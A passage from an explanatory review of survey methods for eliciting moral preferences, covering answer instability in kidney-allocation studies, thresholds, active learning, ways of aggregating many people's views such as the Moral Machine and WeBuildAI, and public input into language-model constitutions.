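Comparisons between groups can change, however. Suppose age has a measured effect of 15 points among older respondents, who give the same answer 82% of the time when a question is repeated, and 14 points among younger ones, who do so 68% of the time. The corrected effects are about 19 and 23 points, so the younger respondents care more about age. Across 1,870 comparisons of AMCEs between groups, Clayton and colleagues found that the correction widened the gap in 82%, narrowed it in about 12% and reversed it in about 5%. In a survey on immigration, men and women seemed to differ by four points over immigrants who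 had previously entered the country without authorisation. After correction, the difference was half a point and no longer significant.

These errors may not be careless. Clayton and colleagues had already dropped people who failed an attention check, and found little evidence that inattention explains the remaining disagreement between repeated answers. In moral dilemmas, some of it must come from people who are torn. Suppose everyone leans slightly towards Patient A and has a 60% chance of choosing A each time they are asked. Repeated answers would agree 52% of the time, which makes τ 0.4, and the correction would raise A's share from 60% to 100%. That is the right share of people who lean towards A, but it makes a slight leaning look like a firm, unanimous choice. An indecision option lets researchers see how much of the noise is hesitation before they correct for it.

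### Thresholds, vetoes and other rules

The logit weights in the kidney example imply that enough of one feature can always make up for another. But half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules, and some respondents may have vetoes, such as never putting a violent criminal ahead of anyone else.

Researchers can detect a threshold by estimating a separate effect for each level instead of a single weight per year or per child. Hainmueller and colleagues did this for candidates' ages, comparing each of five older ages with 36. In Keßler and Krumpal's ventilator survey, raising the chance of survival from 20% to 50% added 18.6 points, but raising it from 50% to 80% added only 11.3. Fitting a straight line would have hidden this difference. But the levels have to be close together near the suspected threshold.

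Researchers can measure an interaction between two features by subtracting one AMCE from another. If having dependants adds 20 points for young patients and 2 for old ones, the interaction is 18 points. The random design that supports the AMCE also supports this subtraction, but the margins of error are larger. Eight features make 28 pairs to test, so one or two will look significant by chance. Imai thinks researchers running surveys of the usual size can ignore interactions among three or more features.

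This test can miss a strict order of priority. In the first group of the worked example, being young adds 25 points whether or not a patient has dependants, so the interaction is zero. Yet everyone in the group puts dependants first, so youth adds 50 points when the two patients are tied on dependants and nothing when they aren't. Researchers will find this only if they sort the answers by how the two patients compare on dependants.

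They can also compare a model's predictions with the actual shares for each type of pair. For otherwise identical patients, the logit model fitted to the worked example predicts that 44% will choose the young one, but 60% do. If the old patient has dependants and the young one has none, it predicts 16%, but nobody chooses the young one. Errors this large show that the additive formula is wrong, even if its overall accuracy looks respectable. Smeele and colleagues suggest using machine learning to search for a better formula. Researchers should test the new formula on pairs it was not trained on, because McElfresh and colleagues' neural network easily memorised its 20 answers.

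Detecting vetoes requires pairs that random drawing seldom produces. If a serious crime has a weight of −2 in the kidney example, a patient with a criminal record would tie with one who has none by being 25 years younger and having two more dependants, and any further advantage would win them most of the votes. But if 30% of respondents have an absolute veto, that patient's share can never exceed 70%, whatever their other advantages. To test for this, researchers can include some pairs in which the patient with the record is better in every other way and see whether the share levels off. Answering errors also limit the share (to 85% if τ is 0.15), so researchers need similar one-sided pairs in which neither patient has a criminal record for comparison.

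A smooth average doesn't rule out thresholds in individuals. If everyone has a strict age limit, but the limits are spread evenly between 40 and 80, support for a patient will fall steadily with age over that range, just as it would if people gave each year a constant weight. To tell the two apart, researchers need many answers from each person, and they must be consistent enough to reveal a rule.

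## Whether people give the same answer twice

A respondent who gives a donated kidney to the younger of two patients on Monday might give it to the older one on Thursday. A survey run only on Monday couldn't detect the change. Asking more questions that day doesn't help if each is about a different pair of patients, because an answer that doesn't fit the rest could be a slip or could follow from a rule that the researchers' model leaves out.

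The standard check is a *test–retest* design, in which researchers ask the same people the same question again and compare the answers. *Response stability* is how often a person's answers match. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs. They hid the repeated pairs among dozens of new ones and shuffled the display so that people wouldn't recognise them.

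### Up to twenty askings of one question

One study recruited 30 people and another recruited 82, and both asked each person to complete ten sessions of 60 choices within two weeks. Many dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The second study showed each of these pairs twice per session, so people who finished it judged each one 20 times.

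To measure stability, Boerstler and colleagues count how often a person chose each patient in a pair and divide the larger count by the total. Someone who chose Patient A 17 times out of 20 is 85% stable. The figure can't fall below 50%, because the larger of the two counts is always at least half the total.

Random answers usually score above 50% too. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would be 59% stable on average if asked 20 times, because an exact 10–10 split is rare, and 75% stable if asked twice, because the two answers would match half the time. Stability figures are therefore hard to compare between surveys that repeated their questions different numbers of times.

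These are the results for the six repeated pairs in the second study:

| Pair | Share of all choices that went to the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The high stability on the uncontroversial pairs follows almost automatically from the agreement between people, because hardly anyone can have been switching if 99% of all answers favour one patient. The controversial pairs are more informative, because a group can split 53–47 even when every member is perfectly consistent. On these pairs, people departed from their usual answer roughly one time in seven. Only five of the 52 never departed from it on any of the six pairs. Mouse slips are an unlikely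 explanation, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

People's answers were more stable in the first study, which described patients with four features instead of five. Stability was between 90% and 95% on the three pairs meant to divide opinion, though only one of those pairs did.

A stability of 86% sounds high, but by the calculation used earlier to correct for careless answers, two independent answers from the same person match only

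0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 76%

of the time. Across the whole sample the figure would be closer to 80%, because some people never wavered and others did so often. Even so, if the researchers had asked each of these questions twice, about one person in five would have contradicted themselves.

### What people waver over

Haste doesn't explain the wavering, because people were slower when they gave an unusual answer. On the second controversial pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the wavering either. The patients in one uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, yet people's answers to it were 99% stable.

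Closeness seems to matter more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, used the weights to score the patients, and measured the gap between the two patients' scores in each pair. On the controversial pairs, people with smaller gaps gave less stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this link is built in, because people's answers to the repeated pairs helped determine their weights. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study of the same kind, used only the other pairs to estimate the weights and still found the link.

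People's answers are least reliable when the two options in a pair are nearly balanced. This is a problem for anyone modeling a person's values, because those pairs show where one feature starts to outweigh another.

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's whole way of deciding changed. They fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the choice in all 5.76 million possible pairs. In the second study, predictions from two sessions of the same person matched on 80% of pairs on average. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so the researchers repeated the exercise with simulated respondents who always followed one fixed rule, and the predictions matched on 89% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people changed their decision-making model between sessions.

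The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the simulated respondents never gave a stray answer. A person with fixed priorities who in close cases sometimes picked the patient they ranked lower would also produce models that differ between sessions.

The models of *different* people agreed on 73% of pairs, and Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. But they fitted the models used to compare different people to all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers instead of 60. Models fitted to more data contain less random error, so the comparison probably overstates how much people agree with each other relative to how consistent they are themselves.

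### The same test on trolley cases

People also change their answers to trolley dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, mostly British, six dilemmas in which one death would save five. Participants rated each from 1 (the person definitely should act) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated all six again about a week later, with the characters' names changed. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Reversals ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. The average reversal was 3.6 points, and 54% of participants reversed at least one judgement.

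The 14% and the similar kidney result measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how often two answers conflicted, while Boerstler and colleagues counted how often people departed from their usual answer. If people depart from their usual answer 14% of the time, two of their answers will conflict 20% to 24% of the time. The trolley judgements were therefore probably somewhat steadier than the kidney ones, although another 11% of trolley ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. One would expect the kidney answers to vary more, because Boerstler and colleagues chose their controversial pairs to divide people.

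Most of the reversals in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study seem to have been passing changes, though some people did reconsider. To check whether people had thought about the dilemmas and found better answers, the researchers asked a third time, and 241 people gave usable answers. If the reversals had come from good reasons, the new verdicts should have lasted. Instead, people who had reversed a verdict between the first and second askings had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals.

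### Passing noise or a change of mind

Asking a third time was essential because two different answers could reflect either a lasting change of mind or a momentary lapse.

Suppose 10% of people permanently change their answer between sessions 1 and 2, and a different 10% do so between sessions 2 and 3. Then 90% of people will give the same answer in sessions 1 and 2, and 90% will in sessions 2 and 3, but only 80% will in sessions 1 and 3. If people instead have fixed views but sometimes give a different answer, the share who answer the same way will be equal for any two sessions, however far apart they are.

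*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a statistical version of this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over about four years. It analysed three groups of respondents separately, giving 536 sets of answers. Fixed views with passing deviations explained the answers better in 71% of these sets, and lasting change did in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. Lasting change may be more common over longer periods. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer studies that attitudes change after major life events.

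*Moral Change or Noise?* returns to kidney allocation. Its results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart, and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and again six pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

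The researchers fitted a model to each session and found that models from sessions further apart in time agreed less. Lasting change in people's preferences would produce this pattern, but the correlation between time apart and agreement was weak (−0.12), so gradual change can explain only a little of the disagreement.

They then divided people at the median on two measures: how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were, and how well their session models agreed. Of the 404 people, 147 were in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. People with steady answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. People who were unsteady on both measures used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

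Both patterns are ambiguous. Someone who comes to rely on a single feature may have worked out what matters most, or may be tired of reading the other seven. If someone keeps changing the weights, they may have no settled view yet, or they may be considering each case carefully on its own terms. The researchers conclude that they can't distinguish between these explanations from choices alone, even when people have made hundreds of choices.

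People who wavered were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

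The networks could make these extra mistakes even if they had learned each person's usual view correctly. If a person chooses Patient A 86% of the time, a program that always predicts A is still wrong 14% of the time. A second result is better evidence of real change. For the unsteady group, networks trained on a single session tended to become less accurate as more time passed between that session and the questions being predicted. This decline was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. If people had strayed from their usual views at a constant rate, a network would be equally inaccurate at any later date. But accuracy would also decline if people grew more careless as the study went on.

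### Averaging or asking again later

If the changed answers are noise, the remedy is to ask each question several times and take the most frequent answer. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it 95% of the time, and the majority of five will match it 98% of the time.

If a person has changed their mind, averaging their answers misrepresents their current view. Suppose a respondent favours the heavier drinker in three sessions, then realises they have been ignoring the other patient's much longer wait, and favours that patient in the last two. The majority answer is then the view they have given up. A designer should instead give recent answers more weight, or ask again later, once the new view has had time to settle.

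A lasting change in someone's answers isn't enough to decide which remedy to use, because fatigue can also cause one. If people stop reading most of the features, a system that follows their latest answers will reproduce that shortcut. Consistent answers don't prove careful thought either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the people with the steadiest answers relied on few features but said they had used more.

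Sometimes neither remedy works. A person who considers two patients equally deserving may pick one at one session and the other at the next without having made a mistake or changed their mind. Averaging 20 of their answers would probably produce a narrow majority for one patient, which would look like a preference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients, so a system needs to know when a respondent is indifferent. An indecision option would help, as would showing people their conflicting answers and asking which they stand by and why.

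### Letting each answer choose the next question

Repeating questions takes time, and researchers often want to ask fewer questions. One way to do this is *active learning*, in which a program uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question.

Suppose a respondent thinks having a child should make up for being older, up to some limit between 0 and 32 years. The first question compares a childless patient with a parent who is 16 years older. If the respondent chooses the parent, the limit must be above 16, so the program sets the next gap at 24 years, and so on. Each answer halves the range, and five answers narrow it to a single year. Random questions would usually take far longer, because earlier answers would already have settled many of them.

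Suppose the respondent's real limit is 10 years, but they happen to choose the parent on the first question. Every later question will be about gaps of more than 16 years, and the program will estimate a limit just above 16 even if they answer those questions consistently. If each answer had a 14% chance of being stray, all five would be right less than half the time. The risk may be greater in practice, because the program picks close cases, where people waver most.

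Real programs handle more features and can allow for mistakes. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested two of them against randomly chosen questions. One picks the pair of patients closest to the point where its current model's prediction would switch from one patient to the other. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many models that could explain the answers so far and picks the question on which their predictions differ most. The respondents were simulated, so the researchers knew their true priorities and could make those priorities unstable in different ways.

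When priorities stayed fixed, both methods learned faster than random questioning. When priorities changed partway through, the outcome depended on the number of features and the timing of the change. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method recovered well. In one test, where respondents started using only their most important feature, it overtook random questioning again within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, up to the 50-question limit. They had chosen their questions to learn about priorities the respondent no longer had.

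The Bayesian method kept its advantage when the noise came from respondents who had fixed weights but sometimes gave the wrong answer in close cases. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, the method helped only if the variation was small. Active learning also lost much of its advantage when respondents relied on many features missing from the program's model.

Simulations can't show which of these cases resembles real people. The kidney studies suggest that people often waver in close cases, which the Bayesian method can tolerate, and that their weights may also change somewhat, which it can't. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving them less weight if a designer expects views to form during the survey. Including some random questions and repeating an early one near the end would also be sensible, so that a change can show up in answers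 to questions the program didn't select.

### Steady averages from unsteady people

Many individuals can change their answers while the group's answer stays nearly the same, because people who switch from A to B cancel out those who switch from B to A. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) asked 220 Germans how much nine aspects of health and wellbeing, such as pain and loneliness, mattered, and asked again two weeks later. Only 42% named the same aspect as most important both times, but the group's average weights were similar.

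*Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports a similar result for choices between treatments. Only 58% of repeated choices matched, but the share choosing each option did not differ significantly between the first and second time the question was asked.

For public policy, it may only matter that the overall result is stable. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a survey about health gains for children and adults, argues that decision makers need to know whether repeating the study would give the same overall findings, more than whether each respondent is consistent. The ordinary margin of error already allows for people wavering independently of one another. If a survey asks 1,000 people once and 53% choose Patient A, the margin is about three points either way, whether 530 of them firmly prefer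 A or all 1,000 are torn, each with a 53% chance of choosing A.

Boerstler and colleagues argue that because people sometimes changed their answers, it is hard to be certain that the group preferred A in the pair that split 53–47. Their small sample is a bigger reason for doubt. By a rough calculation, chance in who the 52 participants were could move the result by about 11 points either way, while changes in each person's answers would largely average out because the question was asked so many times.

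Averages are less trustworthy when something shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. A news story about a celebrity's liver transplant might make a whole sample harsher on drinkers that week, and a larger sample would not correct for it. Two surveys can also agree closely while both understate the size of a majority, because random answers pull each result towards 50%.

The share choosing A can also hold steady at 53% whether people have firm views or are torn between the options. If 53% firmly prefer A and 47% firmly prefer B, any rule will overrule many people's settled views, whereas if everyone is torn, few people would object to a coin toss. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking a fraction of the sample the same question again a week or two later.

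When a system models one person, other people's errors can't cancel out that person's own. A decision aid for a transplant surgeon, for example, might learn from what the surgeon happened to think on one afternoon. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single session adequate when the answers are likely to be clear, or when 80% to 90% stability is good enough. For decisions as serious as who gets a kidney, they recommend against basing policies on studies in which participants answered only once.

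## Combining many people's answers into one rule

Even people whose answers never change disagree with each other. A designer who wants a single rule has to choose whom to ask and how much weight to give each person's answers. Either choice can change the rule, even if everyone's views stay the same.

### Who is asked

The Moral Machine accepted answers from anyone who found the website. Researchers can instead recruit a quota sample, which matches the population on characteristics such as age and gender, or survey the people a system will affect, such as kidney patients and donors.

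Awad and colleagues say that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult, and that testing nine features in each would have been close to impossible. They add that visitors to their site arguably resemble the internet-connected people who will buy driverless cars first. But those cars could also hit pedestrians who would never visit such a site.

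Bigman and Gray used more representative samples than the Moral Machine, and their forced-choice results pointed in the same direction. The choice of sample therefore seems to have mattered less than whether people could ask for equal treatment. But a sample matched on age and gender may still be unrepresentative in other ways, and people who sign up for online surveys are volunteers too.

Researchers can also reweight a lopsided sample. Suppose 700 men and 300 women answer a survey in a country where each group makes up half the population. The researchers count each man as 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71 of a person and each woman as 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67. If 60% of the men and 70% of the women choose Patient A, reweighting raises A's share from 63% to 65%. It also makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the 1,000 answers now carry about as much information as 840 equally weighted ones.

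Reweighting by gender can't reverse a result if men and women lean the same way. Awad and colleagues found such agreement among the 492,921 visitors who answered optional questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Whichever characteristic they used to split these visitors in two, both groups had the same nine preferences, though not equally strongly. So it is unsurprising that reweighting the American answers changed little.

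The more serious limit is that visitors may differ from non-visitors of the same age and gender. For example, people who enjoy online dilemmas may be unusually willing to rank lives.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues formed their three clusters by grouping countries that had at least 100 respondents and similar patterns across the nine average effects. Besides the Eastern and Southern clusters described earlier, they found a "Western" cluster containing North America and much of Europe. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets than the other two, and stronger preferences for women and fit people. The clusters agreed closely only on how much to favour pedestrians over passengers and law-abiding people over jaywalkers.

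Some of the differences correlate with social conditions. Visitors from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and those from collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for saving the young. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for saving high-status people.

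Awad and colleagues treat these correlations as evidence that the answers are meaningful despite the self-selected sample. Careless answers would be unlikely to correlate with a country's inequality. But the correlations would look the same if visitors in every country favored the young by ten points more than the public does. They are therefore better evidence of differences between countries than of the size of any country's preference.

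The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Each session included only two gender dilemmas, so 101 people completing one session each would give about 200 answers on gender. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for that country's gender effect would be 14 points, which is larger than the worldwide effect of 12 points. The worldwide averages pool everyone's decisions, so the country with the most respondents counted thousands of times as much as the one with the fewest. Weighting countries by population, or giving each country equal weight, would produce different averages.

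A carmaker could avoid a worldwide average by following each country's own preferences. Its cars would then change whom they spare when they cross a border, and would favour high-status people most in the most unequal countries.

### Using the answers only to break ties

Freedman and colleagues gave public opinion a much smaller role in their kidney exchange. In their first survey, 80 of 100 people said a kidney policy should consider age, and 10 said it should ignore it. The figures were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for dependants. The researchers stopped at three features because support dropped sharply after the third. They had given age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised its count.

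Their second survey produced the scores below for the eight possible patients, where "cancer" means skin cancer in remission. The first set of scores treats each patient separately, and the second calculates each score from three feature weights.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Separate score | Score from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
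| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The paper prints the last column in a different order, but the numbers fit the model's formula only in the order shown here.) The two sets of scores are close, so three weights describe the pooled answers to these questions almost as well as eight separate scores.

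The scores predict people's choices but don't measure the value of each patient's life. The top score is about 360 times the bottom one, which means only that nearly everyone would choose the top-scoring patient over the bottom-scoring one. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) criticize Freedman and colleagues' weights on this point, arguing that if 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

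Freedman and colleagues limited the damage by running their algorithm in two stages. The first stage finds the largest possible number of transplants, counting each equally. The second stage picks the set of swaps whose patients have the highest total score, considering only sets that achieve this number.

Suppose a patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients with blood type B each have a type A donor. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others. Either swap would allow two transplants, so the scores decide which type B patient gets a kidney. If another set of swaps allowed three transplants, the algorithm would choose it regardless of the patients' scores. Freedman and colleagues designed it this way because they had not asked respondents to weigh different numbers of patients against each other.

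They then simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. Both versions found matches for about 62% of patients. The rate was about the same for every type of patient without the scores, but with them, patients at the top of the table got matches nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the change was in pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are the hardest to match.

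The researchers also replaced the scores with nearly equal weights in the same order, falling in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. This can change which group is saved. For example, the first and last patients in the table together outscore two patients of the second type under the original scores (1.003 against 0.472), but not under the nearly equal weights (1.993 against 1.998). In the simulations, however, both sets of weights gave very similar results.

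Using the scores only to break ties makes errors in them less harmful. A wrong score can't reduce the number of transplants in any day's matching, and it usually changes little unless it puts patients in the wrong order. But a wrong order can repeatedly harm the same people. If the public is wrong to count drinking against patients, heavy drinkers with type O blood will keep losing ties because of that error.

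Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They would want the people making the judgements to have expert advice, for example about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. But they doubt that medical training makes doctors better at judging how much a patient's dependants should matter.

### Averaging a model of each voter

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18.3 million Moral Machine decisions from 1.3 million visitors, whom they call voters, to build a separate model of each person. They then combined the models instead of pooling everyone's answers as Freedman and colleagues did.

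For each voter, they estimated a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of girls or dogs in a group and whether the group was crossing legally. They then averaged each weight across all the voters:

average weight = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) ÷ N

A car facing an unavoidable crash would score every possible outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. The weights are averaged in advance because the car would have no time to run 1.3 million models.

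Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once a single summary model of this kind exists. The highest-scoring option wins, or at least ties for first place, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. This is convenient, but only because the averaging has already settled the voters' disagreements. (*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) proposes further properties that a voting rule for such a system should have.)

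To test the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with the results of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed on 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with a vote, but this doesn't show that the individual models represent the voters. Each voter had made only about 14 choices, fewer than the number of features, so many sets of weights would fit one person's answers equally well. In a simulation with ten features, models based on 30 choices per voter gave the right winner 84% of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92%. They accept that 14 may be too few, and cite later work that improves each model by drawing on other voters' answers.

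Averaging also assumes that each person's priorities are a weighted sum, which rules out thresholds and vetoes. And it assumes that the sizes of different people's weights are comparable. Because these models estimate larger weights for people who answer consistently, averaging two voters with opposite views will produce the more consistent voter's preference, even if the other cares just as much.

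### When the average overrides a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how often a minority gets its way under this system. They imagined a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same weights, and counted only the dilemmas on which the groups disagree.

They represent each group's weights as an arrow pointing towards the features it favours. If the arrows point in similar directions, the groups agree on most dilemmas. The average is a third arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed dilemmas is

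angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the two groups

For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they agree | Disputed dilemmas the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 33% | 21% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30%, and its share falls as the groups move further apart. When the two groups' weights point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's, and the remainder points in the majority's direction.

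Whether this is unfair depends on the comparison. Averaging treats the minority better than a majority vote on each dilemma, which the minority would never win. Under averaging, it wins when its preference is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as strong as the majority's, measured by the difference in scores. A designer who thinks strong preferences should count for more might welcome this. The result is a failing only if a group should win in proportion to its size. In the Moral Machine data, however, averaging rarely changed the outcome. It agreed with the vote among models, which is a simple majority vote when there are two options, on 98% of dilemmas.

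The minority does worse if people misstate their views to influence the result. A majority that knows what the minority will report can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed dilemma whenever the groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its report. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no stable outcome exists.

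This danger seems remote for a large anonymous survey, because respondents choose between pairs instead of reporting weights, and few know how everyone else will answer. It is more realistic for a small panel whose members know each other and have something to gain.

### Other ways to combine the answers

Designers could take the median of each weight instead of the average, so that no individual could gain by exaggerating. But if respondents fell into two groups, each with identical answers, the median would always be the majority's weight, and the minority would never win a disagreement.

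Another option is to pick one person at random and follow that person's model. Nobody would have a reason to lie, and the minority would get its way in proportion to its size. Feffer and colleagues report the objection that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. The result also depends on how often the system draws a name. If it drew a new name for each dilemma, a 30% minority would win about 30% of disputes, but the system could handle identical crashes differently. If it drew only once, the minority would have a 30% chance of deciding every case.

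A third possibility is to keep separate models for people with different views, which at least avoids presenting a compromise that nobody supports as the public's view. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising their voters with a few models instead of one, but leave open how a system should then choose between the models' results. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses differing preferences for kidney allocation.

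Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and they want people to have ways to debate those values. Where a human makes the final decision, a system can also show how each group would choose. There is time for this in a kidney exchange or a food charity, but not in the moment before a car crash.

### Letting people build their own models

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Over a year, the researchers worked with staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors to build 23 individual models.

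Participants first made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation. A program learned from these choices how much weight each person gave each feature. Participants could then write their own scoring rule, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned model. Finally, the researchers showed them graphs of the learned model and the written rule, without saying which was which, along with the cases where the two disagreed. Of the 15 people who completed the process, ten chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written.

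Inspecting the models exposed differences that a survey would have missed. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. A staff member emphasised travel time in her choices but favoured poorer areas in her written rule, and she chose the learned model because she thought practical concerns mattered most. One recipient's written rule predicted only 76% of his choices, compared with 90% for the learned model, but he preferred his rule because he thought policy should rest on principles instead of case-by-case decisions.

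Lee and colleagues combined the models using the *Borda rule*. Each model ranks all the possible recipients, and each recipient gets points based on its position. With three recipients, the first gets two points, the second gets one, and the third gets none. The recipient with the most total points comes first.

The models' votes were weighted by role, as all but one participant thought they should be. On average, participants gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three staff members took part, each had about 15 votes out of 100, while each of the six donors had fewer than two. Donors also thought their own group should have little say, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

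The charity's dispatchers saw a list of 12 recommended recipients, with each one's points and its average ranking by each group, and made the final decision themselves. This display shows disagreements between groups that a single score would hide. One volunteer worried that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, and hoped they would reconsider after seeing how other groups ranked the same organisations.

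Lee and colleagues tested the combined system on 1,760 past donations:

| Measure | Staff decisions | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance travelled | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These results can't all be credited to the participants' values, because choosing recipients at random produced even less inequality, with a score of 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that those values had an effect, because random choice did not produce it. The test also applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face. It excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take the type of food being donated, but dispatchers also need someone to answer the phone and accept the donation.

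The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. Nearly all the participants were white. Asking the people a system affects still requires someone to decide who counts as affected.

Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes "Suggested Nonprofits", a feature that grew out of research with Lee and now ranks possible recipients for dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue and other charities. It first removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't received a donation recently. It doesn't use local data on food insecurity, because some areas lack such data. The description doesn't mention individual models or voting,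 so the tool seems to have kept some of the features the researchers identified but not their method of giving each stakeholder a say. UT Austin's *Current Projects* describes continuing work with an international food rescue organisation on how to scale up the full method.

Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that the organisations that had been receiving the fewest donations have received twice as many since the tool was introduced. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group. Some increase would be likely without the tool, because organisations selected for having unusually few donations tend to return towards their normal level.

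## Using such answers to train and test language models

Each system described so far makes one kind of decision, such as ranking kidney patients or food pantries. A chatbot answers questions on any subject, so no short list of features could cover its choices. Developers of general-purpose language models still use survey answers as public advice on how a model should behave, as ratings for training it, and as a human baseline for its choices.

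### Public input on a model's rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles used to judge draft responses. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what such a list should contain. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add statements for others to vote on. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

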